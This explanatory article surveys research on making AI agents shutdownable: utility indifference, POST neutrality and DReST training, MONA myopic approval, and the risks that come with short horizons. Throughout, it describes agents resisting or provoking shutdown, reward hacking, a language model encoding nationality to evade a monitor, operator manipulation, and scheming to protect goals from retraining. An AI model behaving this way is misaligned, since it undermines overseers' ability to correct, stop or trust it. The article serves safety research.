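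The correction also removes any reason for the agent to maintain the button. Suppose the button's wire has come loose, and the agent would lose 0.1 points by fixing it. If it leaves the wire loose, it continues and gets 10 points. If it fixes the wire, it gets 9.9 points whether or not anyone presses the button, so it doesn't make the repair. In 2015, Armstrong, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, which they called *corrigibility*. Thorstad lists their four conditions, which include a tendency to repair broken safety measures and to preserve people's ability to correct the system as it changes.

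Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that such an agent also plans as though nobody will ever shut it down. Suppose an investment takes 1 point now and returns 3 points next year, but there is a 99% chance that people shut the agent down before the return arrives. The investment loses 0.97 points on average, but the agent makes it anyway because the correction gives it the missing return.

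### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong instead asked which learning algorithms are *safely interruptible*, meaning that people can override the agent's actions during training without teaching it to avoid being overridden.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for going through a doorway, but half the time a supervisor stops it there and it earns nothing. A detour around the supervisor loses 2 points, so it earns 8. The SARSA algorithm updates its estimates using the action the robot takes next, even if the supervisor forced it. It estimates the doorway's value at 5, so the robot learns to take the detour. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whichever action the robot takes, so it estimates the doorway's value at 10 and the robot keeps going there. With enough training, and enough uninterrupted chances to try every action, Q-learning reaches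 the policy it would have learned without a supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong also modified SARSA to use the action the robot would have chosen by itself.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test by Leike and colleagues that fits this theory. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C, which learns from the results of the actions it took, learned to resist it. GRPO and similar methods for training language models also learn from the results of the actions taken, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

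The guarantee also depends on the software recording the supervisor's intervention as a forced action. If the software records it as the end of the episode, Q-learning also assigns the doorway a value of 5 and learns to take the detour.

### Making shutdown the goal

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving the agent the goal of shutting itself down and requiring it to do useful work before it can. Martin and colleagues suggested negative rewards with a similar aim.

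An agent like this won't resist shutdown, but it may provoke people into shutting it down. Suppose it gets 1 point for being shut down, which it can bring about by finishing 100 steps of work or by misbehaving badly enough in one step to alarm people. At γ = 0.99, the work is worth 0.37 and misbehaving is worth 0.99. Without discounting, the two are equal, but even a small risk of failing at the work makes misbehaving the better choice. Thornley and colleagues give this as a reason not to train agents to prefer early shutdown. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem, however, doesn't forbid agents from causing shutdown requests, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

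### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to be neutral about when people shut them down. A trajectory is the agent's whole run, up to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

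"Preference" refers only to behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, suppose an agent prefers trajectories that leave more money in its user's account:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| $300, long run | $3, long run | Always $300 |
| $5, short run | $3, long run | Random |
| $5, short run | $300, long run | Random |

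No single score for each trajectory can produce these choices, because the short run would need the same score as both long runs, but the agent prefers one long run to the other. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. Thornley compares the agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. A person would eventually prefer one flavor if it were improved enough, but no amount of money makes Thornley's agent prefer a long run to a short one.

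Such an odd agent is useful because indifference is fragile when preferences are complete, as theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show. If a short run and a long run are equal in value, any improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it. Utility indifference therefore has to keep adjusting the compensation to keep the two equal. POST avoids this because the agent's lack of preference between runs of different lengths doesn't depend on their being equal in value.

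Incomplete preferences can leave an agent open to exploitation. It might swap a good long run for a short one, then the short one for a worse long run, because it has no preference between the options in either trade. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, without completing its preferences. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way, but the relevant question for a designer is whether an agent can be trained to do it.

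### Why the agent wouldn't pay to delay shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. Resisting might fail, and people might change their minds about a shutdown that the agent has allowed. Every length therefore has some probability whether or not the agent resists, so it is choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths.

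In Thornley's example, an agent that wants only paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at either episode length, and the likelihood of each length doesn't affect the agent's choice.

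This step relies on a further principle, that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley expects training to teach competent agents this anyway, since such bribes waste the user's money. The principle, together with POST and some technical conditions, implies *neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives up anything to shift probability between episode lengths, whether to delay shutdown or to hasten it.

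Neutrality alone doesn't determine every choice. Suppose an agent can take $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent sums an option's value across the possible lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

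The designer can give some episode lengths more weight than others, and the agent then plans as if shutdown came at each length with a fixed probability that the designer chose. Weights that shrink by a factor of γ for each extra step reproduce ordinary discounting, as long as the reward on each step doesn't depend on when shutdown comes. A designer who trains for neutrality therefore still has to choose a horizon.

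### The DReST reward

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent attempts the same task many times, and its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and the best it can do is choose at random.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a small grid in which the agent has two steps before shutdown. Without delaying shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button that adds a step, it can reach a coin worth 4. On attempt i, the reward for a coin of value c is

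λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at this length. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same basic reward of 1. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen a length with how often it would have done so by choosing all lengths equally. With λ = 0.9, the rewards for collecting the best coin are:

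| Attempt | Earlier choices | Reward for a short run | Reward for a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Long | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Long, long | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Long, long, short | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Over 32 attempts, an agent that always presses the button earns about 15.9, while one that presses it at random half the time earns about 32.7 on average. If the agent presses the button but collects the coin worth 2, its reward for that attempt halves, so it still earns more by doing well at whichever length it chooses. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes expected total reward over two or more attempts chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

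They measure these two properties separately. The *neutrality* score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, it runs from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an even split. The *usefulness* score is

Σ p(l) × (average value collected at length l) / (most possible at length l).

Suppose an agent presses the button 80% of the time and then collects an average of 3 out of 4, but always collects the full 2 when it doesn't press. Its neutrality is 0.72 and its usefulness is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

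### Results in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents on one grid at a time, with a separate policy entry stored for each situation. With an ordinary reward, the agents almost always pressed the button. With DReST, they pressed it about half the time, and they learned to collect the right coins about as quickly as with the ordinary reward.

In a realistic task, the designer may not know m, the most the agent could achieve at each length. Thornley and colleagues tested what happens without this information by leaving m out and making one coin worth up to ten times more or less than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means the split between lengths was no more uneven than about 89% to 11%. They argue that a rough estimate of m is therefore good enough, and that a lower λ could make up for a worse estimate.

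Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on 200 new ones, which were rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The agents trained with DReST were more useful than ordinary agents on new grids but less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduced overfitting. If so, other ways of adding randomness might help ordinary agents just as much. The usefulness score doesn't count the benefit of choosing a longer run in which there is more to collect, so it can't measure how much agents lose by being neutral.

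### Results with language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the grids, then gave it the option of influencing a human overseer to gain a higher expected score. A model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for one trained with DReST. However, a model that had learned to choose between two options at random would also score about 47%.

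The same team's later post on LessWrong, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts in which each option led to a definite length and score. They then tested the models on 500 prompts with uncertain lengths, where making a longer run more likely raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length, as in the paperclip example.

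| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality score on new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, because both models ended well below 50%. Neither model had seen uncertain lengths in DReST training, so the results support Thornley's prediction that POST leads to neutrality. But a neutral agent would never pay, and these models would still have paid in about a quarter of cases if the researchers had sampled their answers.

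The team also checked whether the models had learned the intended rule. A neutral agent should influence shutdown when doing so improves its score at every episode length. Qwen usually did, but Llama often didn't even then. Llama seems to have learned a rule closer to "don't affect shutdown", which may be a safer mistake than the opposite one but isn't the rule the theory describes.

### When a longer run is worth more

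Thorstad's main objection is that length often matters for good reasons. If a short run collects 2 coins and a long run collects 100, an agent that chooses between them at random averages 51. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, but the usefulness score stays at its maximum.

Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would be better off if they hadn't paid their taxes. Their mistake is ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which a shady character demands $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. A neutral agent doesn't prefer a long episode to a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency but doesn't fully answer Thorstad,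 because the agent's user may well prefer the long episode.

Thornley acknowledges this drawback with an example. An agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100, but stealing raises its chance of being shut down first from 1% to 99%. Legal work earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more at either episode length. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, which it won't resist, and retrain it to care about the law. This works for a theft that people notice and can reverse, but less well when the first offense does lasting damage.

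The loss is smaller in most ordinary work, because the user can decide how long to run the agent. Neutrality is a drawback mainly when the agent itself has to act to keep running. Physical damage needn't be one of these cases if "shutdown" means receiving a particular signal. Under that definition, a robot hit by a car hasn't been shut down, so it still has reason to look both ways before crossing a road.

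### When a neutral agent might still resist

The argument that neutral agents will allow shutdown assumes that resisting it leaves them worse off at every episode length. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power, but discusses several exceptions.

An agent might block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only shutdown button. Installing several buttons would make this unlikely.

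A second exception is when successful resistance is evidence of the agent's abilities. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips afterwards instead of 2. With equal weights, resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put in very little effort and probably fail. This is reassuring only if weak resistance can't succeed, but it can succeed if the agent can keep running just by ignoring a command.

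An agent can also gain by committing itself in advance. Suppose it will earn $2 in its first two steps. Half the time, it will then run for a third step that earns nothing. The other half, the third step is worth $3, but people will probably shut the agent down first. The agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only in the second case, raising the overall chance of earning the $3 from 10% to 40%. Average earnings in three-step runs would rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while two-step runs would still earn $2. A neutral agent would therefore build the robot if it were free. If the agent gave both run lengths equal weight, it would build the robot at any cost below about 42 cents. Thornley expects such commitments to cost more than they are worth in practice, and expects a neutral agent not to pay extra to hide them.

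The agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. In a reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone doesn't rule this out. Exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to create different agents secretly, so people would have a good chance of noticing. But an agent might find it easiest to use an existing system that isn't neutral.

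Neutral agents still plan for the possibility of shutdown, which Thornley counts as an advantage over utility indifference. This planning solves the problem of investments that will probably never pay off. But it doesn't give the agent a reason to repair a loose wire in the shutdown button, since the repair uses resources and only makes early shutdown more likely. The designer would have to reward repairs directly.

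### Whether neutrality is easier to train than obedience

Thornley presents neutrality as a third line of defense, in case designers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley argues that neutrality is likely to hold even if the other two fail, because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward correctly, whereas deciding what counts as resistance requires judgments about what people want. For example, keeping a user happy and manipulating a user can both postpone shutdown, but only manipulation counts as resistance.

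Thorstad doubts that the first two defenses are as weak as this suggests. Another of Thornley's theorems is that an agent that expects to do better by continuing will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about what follows from pressing or blocking the button, not about having interfered with it. An agent that respects people's requests would violate this assumption. Thorstad's example is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. If ordinary training produces agents like that, neutrality sacrifices performance for little benefit.

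Experiments could help settle this. Planned work on DReST would compare how well POST and alternative conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations, and would test agents that operate computers and browse the web. A fair comparison would train one group of models to satisfy POST and give another the same amount of training in complying with shutdown requests, then offer both an easy way to resist shutdown that neither had seen before.

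## Short horizons as a safety measure

Training for neutrality changes how an agent treats the length of its run, but leaves it free to plan far ahead. A blunter approach is to make the agent *myopic*, so that its training counts only immediate or very near reward. At γ = 0, an agent would give up nothing to avoid shutdown, and similar reasoning seems to cover any harmful plan that pays off later. The argument that myopia makes agents safer has three premises:

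1. Harmful plans take several steps, and the reward comes only at the end.
2. Training with a short horizon doesn't reinforce the early steps of such a plan, because the reward they lead to doesn't count.
3. An agent won't pursue plans that its training never reinforced.

A myopic agent that copies a password today to use next week would get no credit for copying it. But each premise of the safety argument for short horizons has exceptions, and a myopic agent may fail to learn useful plans.

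The simplest exceptions are harms that take only one step. An assistant that flatters its user gets a good rating for that same reply, so a shorter horizon doesn't remove the incentive to flatter.

### Replacing the agent's foresight with an overseer's

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some long-term planning. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

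immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count. The agent can therefore learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see the point of it.

The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through a combination of steps that the designer wouldn't want. In one test, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With made-up numbers, the choice looks like this:

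| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favors trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making them easy. In the experiment, the ordinary model earned more measured reward, but the MONA model wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models were trained on the same rewards, and the only difference was whether the reward for code also counted toward writing the tests.

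In another test, a model summarized a loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances as needing "careful consideration". Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy but didn't affect the MONA model's, which was about as high as possible without using nationality.

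The last test was a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in a second box, which offsets 100 steps of penalties, more than enough to make up for the detour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from neural-network training data that the MONA team had released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% for the MONA agent.

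These results are strong evidence that a short horizon can remove the incentive for a multi-step hack. They are weaker evidence of how often such hacks would arise elsewhere, because the researchers designed all three environments to contain one. The language-model tasks also had only two steps.

MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The model also has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

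### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer has to judge an action without seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on the outcome instead. They gave the first model's loan summary to a second model, whose training had stopped, and used the reward for the second model's decision as approval. The first model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the second model detected it. The agent was still optimizing only one step, but the approval for that step now included the reward from the later decision.

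Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. The safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer that the overseer predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole attempt and passes its final reward back to each step, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market, which falls between these extremes, could be less safe than it seems, because traders could notice the hidden nationality and bid up the summary, expecting it to score well.

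Heath tried training the overseer from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that achieves almost nothing also cheats very little. It is also weak evidence against learned overseers, because training lasted just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

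The horizon can also be longer than one step. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts rewards for the next M steps and, unlike a low γ, gives later rewards no weight, however large they are. In the camera task, a longer horizon helped the agent when the approval it received was noisy, but also made it more likely to block the camera.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) let the agent plan across a whole episode but try to stop anything outside the episode from affecting its reward. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining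 steps.

Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to go out and seize a bank's computers for it. The episode's rewards would be fixed by the time the operator left the room, so the plan would earn the agent nothing in that episode. It might increase rewards in a later episode, but the agent chooses its actions only for the current one.

A short horizon works as a safety measure only if the agent believes that nothing after the horizon can affect its reward. The agent has to learn how its rewards arise, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience fits this theory as well as the correct one.

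Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favor theories that need less memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, needing three extra units reduces the starting weight by a factor of 1,000. This is meant to penalize theories in which outside events affect the current reward, because they need memory to represent the outside world as well as the room.

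As β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless theories provably approaches 1. The proof assumes that accurate but harmful theories need more memory than the truth, and that the truth is among the theories the agent considers. It doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world many times.

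The room doesn't protect the operator from the agent, which has an incentive to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. The rule about the door also gives the agent an incentive to talk the operator into staying. If 40 steps remain and the agent expects 0.5 points on each, it loses 20 points when the operator leaves.

### A call to regulate long-term planners

Michael Cohen, Kolt and colleagues later turned the concern about long horizons into a policy proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They argue that agents that plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. A capable agent could behave well whenever people test it, so tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, strictly control the resources needed to build them,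 and make reporting mandatory.

A regulator would need a way to tell which agents have long horizons. The discount factor alone isn't enough, because the horizon in hours also depends on how long each step lasts. *Position* (2025) suggests basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. These would be easier to observe from outside, but an agent can act alone for a long time without planning far ahead, and a short sequence can be part of a long plan.

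### How myopic learners can acquire long-term incentives

Setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee that training ignores the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
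|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

"Cooperation" here means accepting a loss now for a benefit later, which the designer of a myopic agent wants to prevent. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next step, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect.

Simple learners with γ = 0 did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5, so the copying spreads cooperation even though each learner's own updates favor defecting. Large populations often ended up cooperating.

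A company could do something similar by accident. Suppose it trains each version of a news recommender on immediate clicks, then keeps whichever version has the most users after a month. Choosing versions this way rewards long-term effects that the training ignores.

Q-learning sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent tends to repeat its actions. If 90% of its defections follow a defection and 90% of its cooperations follow a cooperation, the averages become −0.4 and −0.1. Cooperating then looks better because the agent attributes the benefit of its previous action to its present one.

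Krueger and colleagues partly fixed the problem by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to another learner. This mostly removed the problem in the small tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved predictions of what users would click, but also changed users' interests faster and further.

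### When a longer horizon protects users

A recommender can raise its future reward by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) identifies three ways a longer horizon affects this incentive. It makes slower kinds of influence possible, gives the agent more time to make up any reward it loses while influencing someone, and makes the agent account for harm that appears later.

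In the paper's example of an agent recovering an early loss, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the agent 100 points but turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. If doing nothing earns 0, showing him one at every step loses 100 points over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three, so a one-step horizon protects Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of simple cases like this, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user if the influenced user gives a higher average reward.

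Clickbait works the other way. Suppose a trusting reader gives 3 points for a clickbait article and 2 for an ordinary one. After one clickbait article, the reader stops trusting the site and gives only 1 point for anything. These are the highest totals after each first choice:

| Steps counted | Clickbait first | Ordinary article first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 12 | 21 |

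The one-step recommender chooses clickbait, while one that looks two or more steps ahead starts with an ordinary article. The longer plans still end with clickbait, for the same reason that the power planner empties its reservoir. If the recommender replans after every article, it never reaches that last step. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

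If neither task ever ends, the threshold with these numbers is γ = 0.5 in both. Below it, the agent leaves Bob alone but gives the other reader clickbait, and above it, the agent does the reverse, so no single γ protects both people. The designer has to know whether the harmful action gives up reward now for more later or gains reward now and loses some later, because the argument for myopia applies only to the first kind.

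### Goals that outlast the episode

Even if training counts only near-term reward, the agent might learn to care about later outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines the *incentivized episode* as the period whose consequences directly affect the training updates. This can be longer than the *intuitive episode*, which is what the designer thinks of as one attempt. In the experiment with population-based training, for instance, each learner's own updates had a one-step horizon, but the copying also responded to the effects of earlier steps.

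The incentivized episode limits which results training can reward, but many goals can lead to the same results. Suppose two agents each manage a shop in month-long episodes. One wants the highest profit this month, and the other the highest over ten years. If they make the same decisions during the month, they earn the same reward and training can't favor either. But if the second agent spends $500 on something that pays off next year, it earns less this month, and training pushes it away from that choice.

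An agent that understood this could earn as much reward as possible in training, so that training left its goals unchanged, and then pursue those goals after release. Carlsmith uses *scheming* to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. He argues that a very wide variety of goals could motivate scheming, if it is a good way to gain power. However, training never directly rewards an agent for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalizes the agent whenever that concern reduces its reward.

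Approval from a far-sighted overseer may weaken this protection. If the shop's overseer approves whatever seems best for the next ten years, the agent may learn to aim for profit over that whole period. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks that comes from reinforcement learning, and that a model could still pursue them for other reasons, such as a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

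### Evidence from models trained on longer tasks

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025 by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, describes how training on long tasks could produce a scheming agent. Tasks such as running a business reward gathering resources and influence, and enough training on them produces an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals. The agent then pretends to share its developers' goals to protect its own, and rewarding good results no longer corrects it.

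In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would cause a catastrophe at 20% to 25%, and in 2025 he still considered it the most worrying route to misalignment. But he wrote that developers had barely encountered it, because they did little training on tasks with long-term goals in the real world. The good behavior of models up to then is therefore weak evidence that models trained to run businesses will behave well.

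The bad behavior of recent models isn't strong evidence of long-term goals either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes this behavior mainly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check, and suggests that it reflects learned habits more than a goal the models deliberately pursue.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a 2026 LessWrong post, considers models that want reward for its own sake. Such a model might care only about reward in its current episode, or also about reward for other copies of itself. The post cites a model that was asked to write instructions for a cheating detector and tried to weaken them, although nobody would use the detector on that episode. The post acknowledges that this is weak evidence that models care about reward beyond the episode, because researchers had deliberately trained this one to cheat.

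Training on episodes that affect each other could remove a model's concern for other copies of itself. For example, if one copy cheats and another is rewarded for honestly reporting it, the second copy loses reward on its own episode by covering for the first. But a model might learn to hide its concern for other copies until after training. For near-future models that want reward, the author gives a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode, 25% that they care about later ones and protect that goal during training, and 20% that they care about later ones without protecting it. These are one person's estimates, and they don't cover how likely a model is to want reward at all.

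*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by researchers at Apollo Research, lists as an open question whether models that seek reward are harder to align. The researchers think the case is strongest for models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later. A more direct test of the argument for myopia would be to train otherwise identical models on short and long tasks, then compare how much each would give up for results after the task ends.

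### What myopia costs an agent that works for days

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes myopic training among its possible safeguards, but says it reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have withheld approval, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

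Other researchers are training agents to work for longer. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for tasks that exceed the usual limits on context and time. The agent substantially outperformed strong alternatives on these tasks and also did well on other coding work. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that training on long tasks is more stable and efficient when the method uses hindsight to decide which of the agent's choices deserve credit. MONA rules this out because the reward for an earlier step would then depend on a later outcome.

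Well-judged approval from an overseer can recover some of the future benefits that a myopic agent ignores. In the earlier example, an agent could write notes for its next job, losing 0.02 expected successes on the present job to gain 0.2 on the next. Without approval, a myopic agent skips the notes. An overseer who expects the notes to be useful can add 0.2 points of approval for writing them, which more than offsets the loss of 0.02.

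The difficulty is providing enough approval. Suppose a three-day job takes 2,000 actions and training uses eight attempts per job. That requires 16,000 judgments, or about 267 hours at one minute each. An AI overseer would be faster, but it might share the agent's blind spots or be easy to fool. Grouping the actions into steps of 50 cuts the judgments to 320, but any harmful plan that fits into 50 actions then becomes a one-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm, and admit that this limit could be severe for very capable agents.

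In January 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it for the systems of that time, which they considered too weak to justify its drawbacks. They recommended better monitoring first. But in their loan experiment, the model learned to use applicants' nationality without triggering the monitor, which shows a danger of using a monitor's verdict as a training reward. They therefore suggest that MONA might be worthwhile earlier where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

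For agents that work for days, a horizon of one action is probably impractical. A designer could let rewards count within each subtask, such as fixing one bug, and use an overseer's approval to judge what the agent leaves for the next subtask. This would give the agent some freedom to find its own methods while removing the direct reward for plans that take days to work. The designer would still need other safeguards against cheating within a subtask, and an overseer who can recognize when the work left for the next one only looks useful.
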